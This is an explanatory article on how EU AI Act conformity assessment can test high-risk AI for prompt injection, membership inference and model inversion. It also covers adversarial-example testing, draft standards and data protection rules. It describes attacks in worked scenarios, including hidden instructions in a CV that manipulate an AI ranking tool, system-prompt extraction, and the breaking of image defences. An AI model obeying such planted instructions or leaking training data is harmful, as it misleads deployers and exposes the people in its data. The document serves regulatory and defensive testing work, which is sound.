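# Testing high-risk AI for prompt injection, model inversion and membership inference: what conformity assessment can reasonably require

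## What the AI Act requires and what the three attacks are

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans a few uses of AI and puts light duties, or none, on most others. High-risk AI systems fall in between. A company may sell one in the Union only if the system meets a set of design requirements and has gone through a conformity assessment, which shows before sale or use that it meets them. Article 15 makes cybersecurity one of those requirements, but the Act gives no figure for how strong an attack a system must withstand.

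The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), now Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules and changed some of the assessment routes, but left Article 15 unchanged. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the old and new wording together.

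### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

Some systems are high-risk because of their use. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) lists the eight areas in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. They include programs that rank job applicants or rate creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task, but the exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

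Article 6(1) also classifies AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and those laws require a third party to assess the product. Since the 2026 amendments, AI that only adds convenience or tunes performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

The Act's own requirements, including Article 15, apply to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. For products in Section B, almost nothing in the Act applies directly, and sector law has to adopt equivalent requirements. The amendments moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Even within Section A, the Commission can limit individual duties from Articles 9 to 15 where sector law already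 protects people at least as well, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. A device manufacturer should therefore check which law its cybersecurity duty will come from before it designs a test around Article 15.

The high-risk requirements apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The general starting date had been 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the European Union said they delayed it because standards and national authorities were late. Under a grace period, a provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date may keep selling units of the same type and model with no new duties, as long as the design stays unchanged. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. The grace period could let some untested systems stay on sale for years, though probably fewer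 of those built on language models, which providers tend to change often.

Most of these duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The employer or bank that uses the system is the deployer.

### The assessment routes

Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the provider assesses its own system without an outside body. Under Annex VII, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a member state for the task) assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. Either way, the provider then draws up an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, and a national authority may later demand proof of conformity.

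Article 43(2) puts seven of the eight Annex III areas under internal control, so the maker of a tool for ranking job applicants is the only one who assesses its attack tests before sale. The Commission can move these areas to the notified-body route.

Biometric systems are the exception. Here the provider may choose between the two routes, but only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. A harmonised standard is a European standard made at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, a system that follows it enjoys a presumption of conformity: authorities take it to meet the requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission may adopt itself when suitable standards fail to arrive. Under Article 43(1) a biometric provider must go to a notified body in any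 of these situations:

- No harmonised standard exists and no common specification is available.
- A harmonised standard exists, but the provider has applied only part of it or none of it.
- Common specifications exist, but the provider has not applied them.
- The Commission has published the standard with a restriction, in which case the duty concerns only the restricted part.

No harmonised standard on AI cybersecurity gives a presumption of conformity yet (the candidate, prEN 18282, is still a draft). If that remains true in December 2027, providers of biometric systems will have no such standard to use for Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Article 43(1) has no express rule for cases where cited standards cover some requirements, such as data governance, but not cybersecurity, so a careful provider would plan for assessment by a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities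 or EU institutions will use the system, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

Products in Section A of Annex I follow their own sector's procedure, with the AI Act's requirements as part of it, even if the system also falls under Annex III. Some product laws let a manufacturer do without a third party if it has applied harmonised standards. For a product containing high-risk AI, the manufacturer may use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The 2026 wording adds that a high-risk AI component does not by itself force the manufacturer to involve a third party. On a plain reading, these two rules conflict until AI standards exist, because until then the manufacturer cannot meet the condition for doing without a third party.

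### The three attacks

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a language-model system act against its intended use. It is direct if the user types it, and indirect if it arrives in a document, web page or other data that the system reads. Suppose an employer uses a language model to summarise and rank CVs. An applicant adds instructions for the model in white text on a white page, where the recruiter can't see them, and the model ranks that CV first. The applicant needs no access to the software beyond the ability to upload a CV. The attack is possible because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material to be processed as one sequence of text, with no firm boundary between them.

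In a *membership inference* attack, the attacker tests whether a given record was in a model's training data. Suppose an addiction clinic trains a model on its patients' records to predict relapse. An insurer that already knows a customer's age, job and medical history enters them into the model and checks its confidence in the prediction. Models are often more confident about records they were trained on than about new ones, so if the confidence is unusually high, the insurer can infer that the customer was a patient at the clinic. The attacker already has the record and learns only whether it was in the training data, but that can be enough to cause harm.

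*Model inversion* is an attack that reconstructs features or examples of the training data from a model's outputs or parameters. For example, if a door-entry system recognises employees by face, an attacker who knows an employee's name can start from a meaningless image and change it step by step, keeping each change that makes the system more confident that the image shows that employee. The result may be a recognisable likeness, even if it matches no photograph in the training set.

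*Training-data extraction* differs from model inversion in that it gets a generative model to output passages or images it has memorised. For example, a letter-writing assistant that a benefits office has trained on old correspondence might, given the right prompts, reproduce a real claimant's address and diagnosis word for word. The two attacks need different measures of success. A tester can compare extracted text with the original character by character, but a face reconstructed by model inversion is an estimate, so somebody has to decide how close a likeness must be to count.

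### Article 15, phrase by phrase

Article 15(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they achieve an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity and perform consistently in that respect throughout their lifecycle. Other articles partly define "appropriate". Article 8(1) ties the requirements to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and Article 9(5) allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the Act does not demand immunity, since nobody can anticipate every attack and attackers keep adapting to defences. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves assessors without a minimum standard for testing. One provider could try ten attacks and another ten thousand on the same kind of system, and both could call the remaining risk acceptable.

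The Act also does not define "consistently" or "lifecycle". Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance in a metric over time could count as consistent performance. For an attack test, this would mean that a result from the day of release must still hold later, including after updates.

The core duty, in the first sentence of Article 15(5), is that a system must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to "alter" its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Someone who breaks into the server room is plainly unauthorised. A job applicant who uses her CV to change the ranking is a less obvious case, because the employer invited her to send it. The sensible reading is that she is unauthorised because she has no authority to change the ranking, even if she has a right to submit a CV. Otherwise the duty would not cover much of indirect prompt injection.

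It is less clear whether the deployer's own staff count as third parties when they carry out a direct injection, for example when a bank clerk prompts the credit assistant to favour a friend. Nolte and colleagues treat jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a language model past its safety limits, as a form of misuse that falls under cybersecurity, which suggests that the clerk should count. His attack belongs in the risk analysis either way, because Article 9(2) separately requires the provider to evaluate risks under reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition includes misuse arising from ordinary human behaviour and from interaction with other AI systems.

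The second sentence of Article 15(5) requires technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte and colleagues interpret "the risks" as those to health, safety and fundamental rights, and "the relevant circumstances" as the known and foreseeable ones that could affect cybersecurity. On that view, an attack that only costs the provider money would carry little weight compared with one that exposes patients.

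The solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures against data poisoning (tampering with the training data), model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples or model evasion (inputs designed to make the model err), confidentiality attacks and model flaws. "Where appropriate" makes the list conditional. For example, a model that predicts pump failures from sensor readings has no training subjects whose privacy an attacker could breach, so its provider can reasonably leave out measures against membership inference. Leaving them out for a model trained on patient records would need strong justification. The measures must also "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, so a test that only counts how many attacks succeeded covers only prevention.

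The Act does not define "confidentiality attacks". Nolte and colleagues take the term from machine-learning privacy research, where it covers attempts to extract information about the training data or the model itself. Membership inference, model inversion and training-data extraction all fit this definition. Membership inference also appears by name in recital 76, part of the Act's preamble. Recitals are not strictly binding, but Nolte and colleagues point out that they have been highly authoritative in the case law of the EU's Court of Justice.

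Prompt injection, by contrast, does not appear by name in Articles 8 to 15, which set the requirements for high-risk systems, or in the articles on standards and conformity assessment. The closest reference in the 2026 amendments is a recital that mentions "runtime prompt guardrails" in connection with the new ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images.

Article 15(5) covers prompt injection without naming it. The CV attack alters the system's output by exploiting a vulnerability, as the article's first sentence describes. Where the attack fits in the article's list is less certain. It resembles an input "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", though a provider could object that a language model which follows an instruction is doing what its developers built it to do. It might also fall under "model flaws", a vague term that Nolte and colleagues read as any flaw that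 lets someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. They also treat the list as non-exhaustive. To decide whether a vulnerability is AI-specific, they propose imagining the AI model replaced with hand-written rules and asking whether the vulnerability disappears. A keyword filter would not follow instructions hidden in a CV, so prompt injection is AI-specific by this test. So is membership inference, since hand-written rules have no training data. A stolen database password would still work if the model were replaced, so it is an ordinary system vulnerability.

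### Does an attack that only learns something "alter" the system?

Confidentiality attacks are on the list, but the word "alter" in the first sentence does not obviously cover them. The insurer in the clinic example sends an ordinary query and gets the answer anyone else would get, so the system's outputs and performance have not changed. An attacker with a copy of the model's parameters can run an inversion on a private computer without contacting the provider's system. Extraction comes closer to fitting the wording, because the letter-writing assistant produces something it never should.

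Article 15(5) lists measures against confidentiality attacks, which would make no sense if it covered only attacks that change what a system does. This is a better argument than saying that the insurer altered the system's "use" by turning a relapse predictor into a register of former patients, which is a stretch. Nolte and colleagues likewise describe the paragraph as protecting integrity, confidentiality and availability, the three usual goals of computer security. The older EU Cybersecurity Act also defines cybersecurity as protecting systems, their users and "other persons affected by cyberthreats", which includes the people in a training set even if they never use the system.

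A provider could still argue that only the first sentence imposes a firm duty, and that "where appropriate" makes measures against attacks that only extract information optional. This argument is weak where the training data is personal, because a leak then affects fundamental rights, which the Act is meant to protect. Data protection law applies alongside the Act in any case.

The wording does affect testing. For prompt injection, the first sentence provides a rough success criterion, which is whether the attack changed the system's use, output or performance. There is no equivalent for confidentiality attacks, so the provider must decide how much leakage is too much. It must do so before testing, because Article 9(8) requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Official benchmarks may not help much, because Article 15(2) requires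 the Commission to encourage measurement methods for accuracy and robustness but leaves cybersecurity to fall under "any other relevant performance metrics".

### Accidents and attacks, systems and models

Nolte and colleagues find two further difficulties that affect how a provider organises its tests. One is the distinction between robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness, in Article 15(4), concerns accidental errors and faults, while cybersecurity, in Article 15(5), concerns deliberate attempts. For example, if a CV contains a sentence copied from a guide to writing prompts and the ranking model follows it, that is a robustness failure if the sentence is there innocently and a cybersecurity failure if the applicant planted it. Machine-learning researchers, however, use "adversarial robustness" to mean resistance to attack, so a test report with "robustness" in its title may well be evidence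 for Article 15(5).

The required levels differ as well. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against accidents but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer a slightly lower standard for cybersecurity, reasoning that a provider can control its own errors better than it can control attackers. The Cybersecurity Act complicates this because it defines cybersecurity more broadly than the AI Act does, to include accidents. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a system certified under a Cybersecurity Act scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them, once the scheme has been cited in the Official Journal.

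The other difficulty is that the requirements apply to systems, whereas most researchers test models. A model is one component of a system, which may also include a user interface, databases, input and output filters, and connections to other software. Nolte and colleagues argue that the provider must assess each component separately and then combine the results to judge the whole system, and they warn that the components' protections may depend on one another.

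For membership inference, testing the model separately is a good start, because the leak originates in the model. The result can still overstate the danger. If the clinic's system shows doctors only "high" or "low" and hides the confidence score, an outsider learns less than a tester with direct access to the model. For prompt injection, a test of the model alone can understate the danger, because it would give the same score whatever the model is permitted to do. A model that follows a planted instruction does limited harm if it can only write a summary. If it can also send e-mail and open personnel files, it could send a whole department's records to a stranger.

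## Which texts to follow while no harmonised standard applies

The Commission has so far cited one harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that this standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires providers to run a quality management system. A provider that follows EN 18286 can show that it has procedures for testing, but not that its product withstands an attack, so it has to show separately that it meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirement.

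If a provider has applied no harmonised standard, its technical documentation must describe in detail how it met the Act's requirements and list the other standards and specifications it used (Annex IV). A few of these texts bind the provider and some create a presumption of conformity, but most serve only as evidence of the "generally acknowledged state of the art" that Article 8(1) requires providers to take into account. That evidence still matters, because a provider that never tested for indirect prompt injection will struggle to explain the omission if all the main technical texts describe the attack.

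### The draft standard on AI cybersecurity

The text closest to a harmonised standard on this subject is prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*. It is a draft, as "prEN" indicates, from CEN and CENELEC, two of the three recognised European standards bodies. Their joint AI committee wrote it to support Article 15(5) and sent it to enquiry, when national standards bodies comment, in May 2026. According to its cover, the text may change without notice and nobody may refer to it as a European Standard. A provider can use it as a guide, but gets no presumption of conformity from it and should not claim to comply with "EN 18282".

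The German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), costs from €149.80. Only the contents list, the introduction and some of the definitions are free to read.

The clauses follow the order in which a provider would do the work. Clauses 6 to 9 deal with the system's circumstances, its vulnerabilities, the threats to it and the resulting risks. Clause 10 deals with protective measures. It takes the attack categories of Article 15(5) one by one and divides each by the article's five verbs, from "prevent" to "control". Clause 11 covers verification and testing, and clause 12 covers documentation. After its general requirements, clause 11 has these headings:

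- life cycle triggers (11.2) and types of cybersecurity testing (11.3)
- poisoning resistance testing (11.4)
- adversarial testing (11.5), with parts on identifying relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and what the attacker is assumed to know
- confidentiality testing (11.6)
- model or algorithm exploitation testing (11.7)
- composite and red-team testing (11.8), where a red team is a group that plays the attacker
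- acceptance criteria (11.9)

A provider can already use these headings as a checklist for its test plan, but it should not count on finding a maximum attack success rate under the last one, acceptance criteria. That section takes up less than a page, since the contents list shows it starting on the same page as clause 12. Threats to generative models, including large language models, get about one page in clause 10, against about three for confidentiality attacks, which is short for the part of the field that changes fastest. The draft also has no normative references, so its requirements do not incorporate any outside document, such as a published test method.

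The definitions are more immediately useful. CEN-CENELEC defines both direct and indirect prompt injection as attacks that aim to influence an AI system's behaviour "contrary to its intended use". Whether an attack has succeeded therefore depends on the intended use, so the provider's description of its product affects the test. If the provider says only that a CV tool "ranks applicants", a tester can't easily tell which changes in rank are failures. If the provider says that the tool ranks applicants by the employer's criteria, an instruction that moves a CV up the list clearly causes a failure.

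It is a little uncertain where prompt injection belongs in Article 15(5)'s list. The draft describes an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which fits a doctored photograph better than a paragraph of planted instructions. Its definition of model evasion is wider and covers any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, including the CV attack. No heading in clause 11 mentions prompt injection, so a provider that follows the draft should state which heading it used for its prompt injection tests.

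The draft defines a *confidentiality attack* as one that compromises the confidentiality of an AI system, for instance by extracting, inferring or reconstructing sensitive information about the training data, the model's parameters or proprietary details such as the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to a language model). A note lists model inversion, membership inference and model extraction as examples. Model extraction here means copying the model itself, which is different from extracting training data, but the definition covers both. A prompt injection that makes an assistant reveal its system prompt is therefore also a confidentiality attack, and the tester should record it under both headings.

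These definitions support the broader reading of Article 15(5), under which the duty covers attacks that only extract information. The draft takes its definition of cybersecurity from recital 76 and includes attempts to compromise a system's "security properties" as well as attempts to alter its use, behaviour or performance.

Two principles in the introduction limit what an assessor could demand under the draft. Under Principle 3, because techniques and tools are not equally mature for every kind of system, a provider may replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with an alternative if it can justify this in the technical documentation. That is sensible for a small company when a method exists only as research code. Under internal control, though, only the provider checks the justification before sale, and the provider is also the one that would have paid for the missing test.

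Principle 4 accepts that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk and offers no guarantee against all possible attacks. It aims for proportionate mitigation, based on evidence and in line with the state of the art. On this view, one successful attack during testing does not by itself mean the system fails. The provider would have to show how often the attack works, what damage it does and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

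### When the standard might take effect

In June 2026, a standards catalogue gave 12 January 2027 as the standard's planned publication date. The German comment period closed on 15 July 2026, and in October the standard was still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its author updated that month. Publication alone would not create a presumption of conformity. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in a February 2026 reply that it first assesses a finished standard and then decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal.

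EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry to application. Its draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), went to enquiry in October 2025, and the final vote closed on 11 June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication at the end of July. After its citation, it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would give a presumption of conformity from about May 2027, some seven months before the high-risk rules apply to Annex III systems.

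That estimate may well be optimistic, because quality management has established examples to copy, whereas experts still disagree about how to test a language model for prompt injection. Seven months is also little time for a provider that has waited for the final text before designing its tests.

### Why the standard is late

The Commission made its first request for AI standards, M/593, in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. In June 2025 the Commission replaced M/593 with M/613, which covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 and had a deadline of August 2025. European Parliament Research records that CEN and CENELEC missed this deadline too.

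The timetable was unrealistic from the start. The first request came more than a year before the Official Journal published the Act, so the committee began work on requirements whose wording could still change. European standards take around six years to develop on average, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). If prEN 18282 appears in January 2027, that will be less than four years after the first request.

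*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) lists AI's stochastic behaviour, meaning that the same input can produce different results, and its dependence on data among the obstacles to standardisation. Both affect attack tests. An injection that fails once may work on a later attempt against the same system, and a membership inference result for one hospital's records is weak evidence about another's.

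The Commission cannot simply write the missing parts. Its officials attend committee meetings as observers without a vote, and in February 2025 about a dozen of them reviewed all the drafts. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that it has no power over a standard's technical content, as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law. It can refuse to cite a standard that fails either condition. Even after citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation. A provider could therefore lose some or all of the presumption of conformity after designing its tests around the standard.

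Outsiders can see little of the drafting. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) says in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) that confidentiality requirements apply to all ongoing projects. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents. In reply to an earlier request from the group, the Commission said it held no documents showing who the experts work for.

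On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She cannot force the Commission to act. The complaint still matters for attack testing, because a company that will have to pass a test has an interest in how hard it is. If outsiders could read the committee's working documents, they could check whether anyone had argued for weaker acceptance criteria, and why.

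### What the Commission can issue itself

*Common specifications* would carry more weight than anything else the Commission could produce without the standards bodies. A system that follows them is presumed to conform, as it would be if it followed a cited standard. A provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, which makes common specifications closer to a default rule than a standard is.

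Article 41 sets two conditions. First, the Commission must have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. Second, the Commission must not have cited a suitable standard, and no citation is expected within a reasonable period. The missed deadlines satisfy the first condition. The second is harder to meet while CEN-CENELEC plans to publish prEN 18282 in early 2027, but each further delay makes it easier.

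The Commission has also been slow to produce common specifications. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* reports that the 2026 amendments cite delays to these specifications, and to standards and guidance, as a reason the original dates were unworkable. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation that would allow more use of such alternatives and cut the average development time to about four years. Parliament and the Council have yet to consider it, so a provider preparing for December 2027 should not rely on it.

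*Guidelines* are quicker to produce. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue them on how to apply the Act in practice, including the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. They do not bind a provider, a national authority or a court, and create no presumption of conformity. An authority would nonetheless need a good reason to fault a provider for following them. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists guidelines on prohibited practices and on the definition of an AI system. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* adds a draft on high-risk classification from May 2026 and a final text on transparency from July. These help a provider find out whether Article 15 applies to its product, but do not explain how to attack the product in a test.

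*Benchmarks* under Article 15(2) are the Commission's weakest tool, because a good score would have legal effect only if a cited standard or a common specification adopted the benchmark.

### Routes through other cybersecurity laws

A provider may also be able to meet Article 15 through a different law. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", a category that includes most connected devices and software. Under its Article 12, a high-risk AI system that falls within its scope counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements on three conditions:

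- The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements.
- The manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities meet that Act's requirements too.
- The EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

To meet the last condition, the provider must demonstrate the level that Article 15 requires, so it still has to know what that level is. The Cyber Resilience Act gives no figure either. The route may save a manufacturer from doing the same paperwork twice, but it does not specify how many injection attempts to make or how much leakage to tolerate.

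Under one of the Act's essential requirements, products must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where the manufacturer's risk assessment makes this applicable. Suppose the maker of a CV-ranking program finds in its own tests that one planted instruction in fifty works. It has then documented a vulnerability, and must either explain why the vulnerability is not exploitable in practice, perhaps because a recruiter reviews every ranking, or fix it before sale.

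The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices, because they have their own law. It often will not cover a service that the provider offers only through a website either, since it covers remote processing only where that supports a product's function. The first standard for the Act appeared on 18 November 2026, and the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes it as a set of generic principles for a wide range of products. More than 30 other standards are in preparation.

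Certificates under the older Cybersecurity Act offer another presumption of conformity, within the limits set by Article 42(2) of the AI Act. The Union's first certification scheme, EUCC, builds on the Common Criteria, a long-established method for evaluating the security of products such as chips and smart cards. EUCC was not written for prompt injection or membership inference. A certificate covering a device's encryption, for example, would not cover whether its model leaks training records.

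### Technical texts without legal effect

Four further technical documents can help a provider show that its tests reflect the state of the art.

ETSI, the third recognised European standards body, has published EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*. The standard grew out of a British government code of practice and sets out 13 principles covering the whole life of a system. Unlike prEN 18282, it is a finished European Standard. But the Commission addressed its AI Act standardisation requests only to CEN and CENELEC and has not cited the ETSI standard for the AI Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity.

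One of those principles requires developers to test models and systems for security before release, and operators to test the system again before deployment. ETSI recommends using independent testers with relevant skills. It also recommends that developers check whether outputs let users work out non-public facts about the model or its training data, and whether outputs give users unintended influence over the system. The first check corresponds roughly to confidentiality attacks and the second to prompt injection. The standard sets no number of attempts or pass mark for either.

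Its companion, TS 104 216, covers how to assess conformity with those baseline requirements. An assessor could use it to structure a review, but a favourable result would show conformity only with ETSI's baseline. An authority could still find that the system falls short of Article 15.

ISO/IEC 27090 is an international guidance document on security threats to AI systems. It sets no requirements, so a provider cannot be certified against it. It was still a draft when CEN-CENELEC sent prEN 18282 to enquiry. CEN-CENELEC adapted its definitions of data poisoning and model theft, so a provider that uses the ISO/IEC document's vocabulary is unlikely to need major rewrites later.

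The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks based on the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. It treats predictive and generative systems separately and covers direct and indirect prompt injection, membership inference and the reconstruction of training data. It has no legal force in Europe and is voluntary even in the United States.

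Of the four texts, NIST's is probably the most useful to a tester writing a plan. An assessor learns very little from the statement "We tested for membership inference". Using NIST's categories, the tester would specify that the attacker wants to learn whether a known patient was in the training data, can send queries and see confidence scores, and has no access to the model's parameters. A second tester could then repeat the work, and an assessor could see which stronger attackers the provider left out.

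### When a model counts as anonymous

Data protection law applies to a provider that trains a model on personal data, independently of the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information, so providers have a strong reason to argue that a finished model contains no personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the Union's data protection authorities, addressed that argument in Opinion 28/2024.

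The Board said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and told authorities to decide case by case. A model qualifies only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood, for any data subject, of somebody extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Each likelihood must be assessed against all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

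The Board expects evidence for such a claim. It advises authorities to look at how widely, how often and how well the provider tested, and mentions resistance to membership inference, model inversion and the regurgitation of training data. One set of tests can therefore serve both laws, but the thresholds differ. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of security, which allows some remaining risk, while under the Opinion a model is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in the data. If an attack on the addiction clinic's model identifies only a handful of patients out of ten thousand, the provider might still argue that its security is appropriate, but it could hardly call the model anonymous.

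The Opinion does not bind companies directly, but it has more force than ordinary guidance because the Board can adopt a binding decision if a national authority does not follow one of its opinions. If a model is found not to be anonymous, its provider must treat the model itself as personal data, which means having a legal basis for keeping and using it and answering requests from the people concerned.

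### The texts in order of legal weight

The table runs from binding law to texts that are only evidence of the state of the art.

| Text | Legal effect | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binds the provider | Applies to Annex III systems from December 2027 |
| GDPR, with EDPB Opinion 28/2024 | The GDPR binds; the Opinion guides the authorities that enforce it | In force |
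| Common specifications | Presumption; a provider that departs from them must justify an equivalent solution | Late, according to the 2026 amendments |
| prEN 18282 | None as a draft; presumption once the Commission cites the final standard | In development, with publication planned for January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 12 | The system counts as compliant if it meets all three conditions | Standards for the Act have begun to appear |
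| Cybersecurity Act certificate | Presumption for whatever the certificate covers | EUCC was not written for attacks on AI models |
| Commission guidelines | Not binding; show how the Commission reads the Act | Available on other subjects, such as prohibited practices |
| ETSI EN 304 223 and TS 104 216 | State of the art | EN 304 223 is a finished standard |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | State of the art | Still a draft in May 2026 |
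| NIST AI 100-2 | State of the art | Published |

prEN 18282 is a better basis for a test plan than EN 304 223, though this choice is closer than the others. CEN-CENELEC wrote prEN 18282 for Article 15(5), and the final version is the most likely source of a presumption of conformity. ETSI has finished EN 304 223, so a provider can safely cite it, whereas CEN-CENELEC may still change its draft. A provider can organise its tests under the headings of clause 11 of prEN 18282 and check them against ETSI's baseline for gaps. It should record which edition of each text it used, so that when the final standard appears it can repeat only the tests affected by the changes.

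## How testing a language-model system differs from classical robustness testing

Much of the vocabulary in these texts, including the "small perturbation" in prEN 18282's definition of an adversarial example, comes from research on image classifiers. The standard test in that field sets a fixed limit on what the attacker may change and produces a single score. A provider testing a CV-ranking tool can reuse some of this method, but several of its assumptions don't hold for a system that reads text and acts on it.

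### The classical test

An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), the changed image must be close to the original by some measure of distance, and the classifier must give it a wrong label. A common measure is the largest change to any single colour value. Image files usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the usual test lets the attacker change each one by at most 8, written as 8/255.

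A toy classifier labels pictures of four grey pixels. It multiplies the pixel values by 2, −1, 3 and −2, adds the results, and labels the picture "cat" if the sum is above zero and "dog" otherwise. A picture with the values 100, 90, 40 and 90 scores 200 − 90 + 120 − 180 = 50, so the label is "cat". Brightening every pixel by 8 raises the score to 66 and leaves the label unchanged. But an attacker who knows the multipliers can lower the first and third pixels by 8 and raise the other two by 8. Each change then lowers the score, by 8 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 64 in total, so the new score is −14 and the label is "dog".

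The same arithmetic shows when an attack must fail. No permitted change can move the score by more than 64, so a picture that scores 70 remains a "cat". A proof that no change within the bound alters the answer is called *certified robustness*. It covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within the bound.

Real networks are too complicated for this calculation, so the tester has to search. The attack program calculates which way to move each pixel to increase the model's error (the *gradient*), takes a small step, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. *Accuracy under attack* is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly afterwards. *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, RobustBench's public leaderboard, measures it with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs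 in ten classes, an ordinary model correctly labels 94.78% of unchanged images and 0.00% under attack with a limit of 8/255.

The best-known defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers train the model on attacked images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard scores 93.6% on unchanged images and 75.28% under attack. The averages for all 98 defended models are 87.49% and 53.44%. For the best model, the attack spoils 19.6% of the answers that were correct, while the total error under attack is 24.7%, which includes images the model already mislabelled. Testers could report either figure as the attack success rate, so they have to state which images they counted.

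Proofs for real networks are harder to obtain. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), Part 2 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, describes how to look for a proof. The developer writes the network as a mathematical function, states the requirement in the same terms, and runs a tool that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The methods can be difficult to apply to large networks.

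Even the bound of 8/255 only roughly ensures that an attacked image still shows the same thing. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% however much computing power developers used. In a small study, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer looked like the objects they were labelled as.

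### Image defences that failed

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference. The developers claimed that all nine could withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, which made step-by-step attacks fail by making the gradient useless, but did not remove the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues designed new attacks for these seven defences and broke six completely and one partly.

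One defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers' strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% by optimising their changes to the image over many random resizings at once. Another defence recoded pixel values in coarse steps and added adversarial training, for a claimed accuracy of 80% under attack. Against Athalye and colleagues' attack, its accuracy was 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone, so the recoding had weakened the model while improving its reported score.

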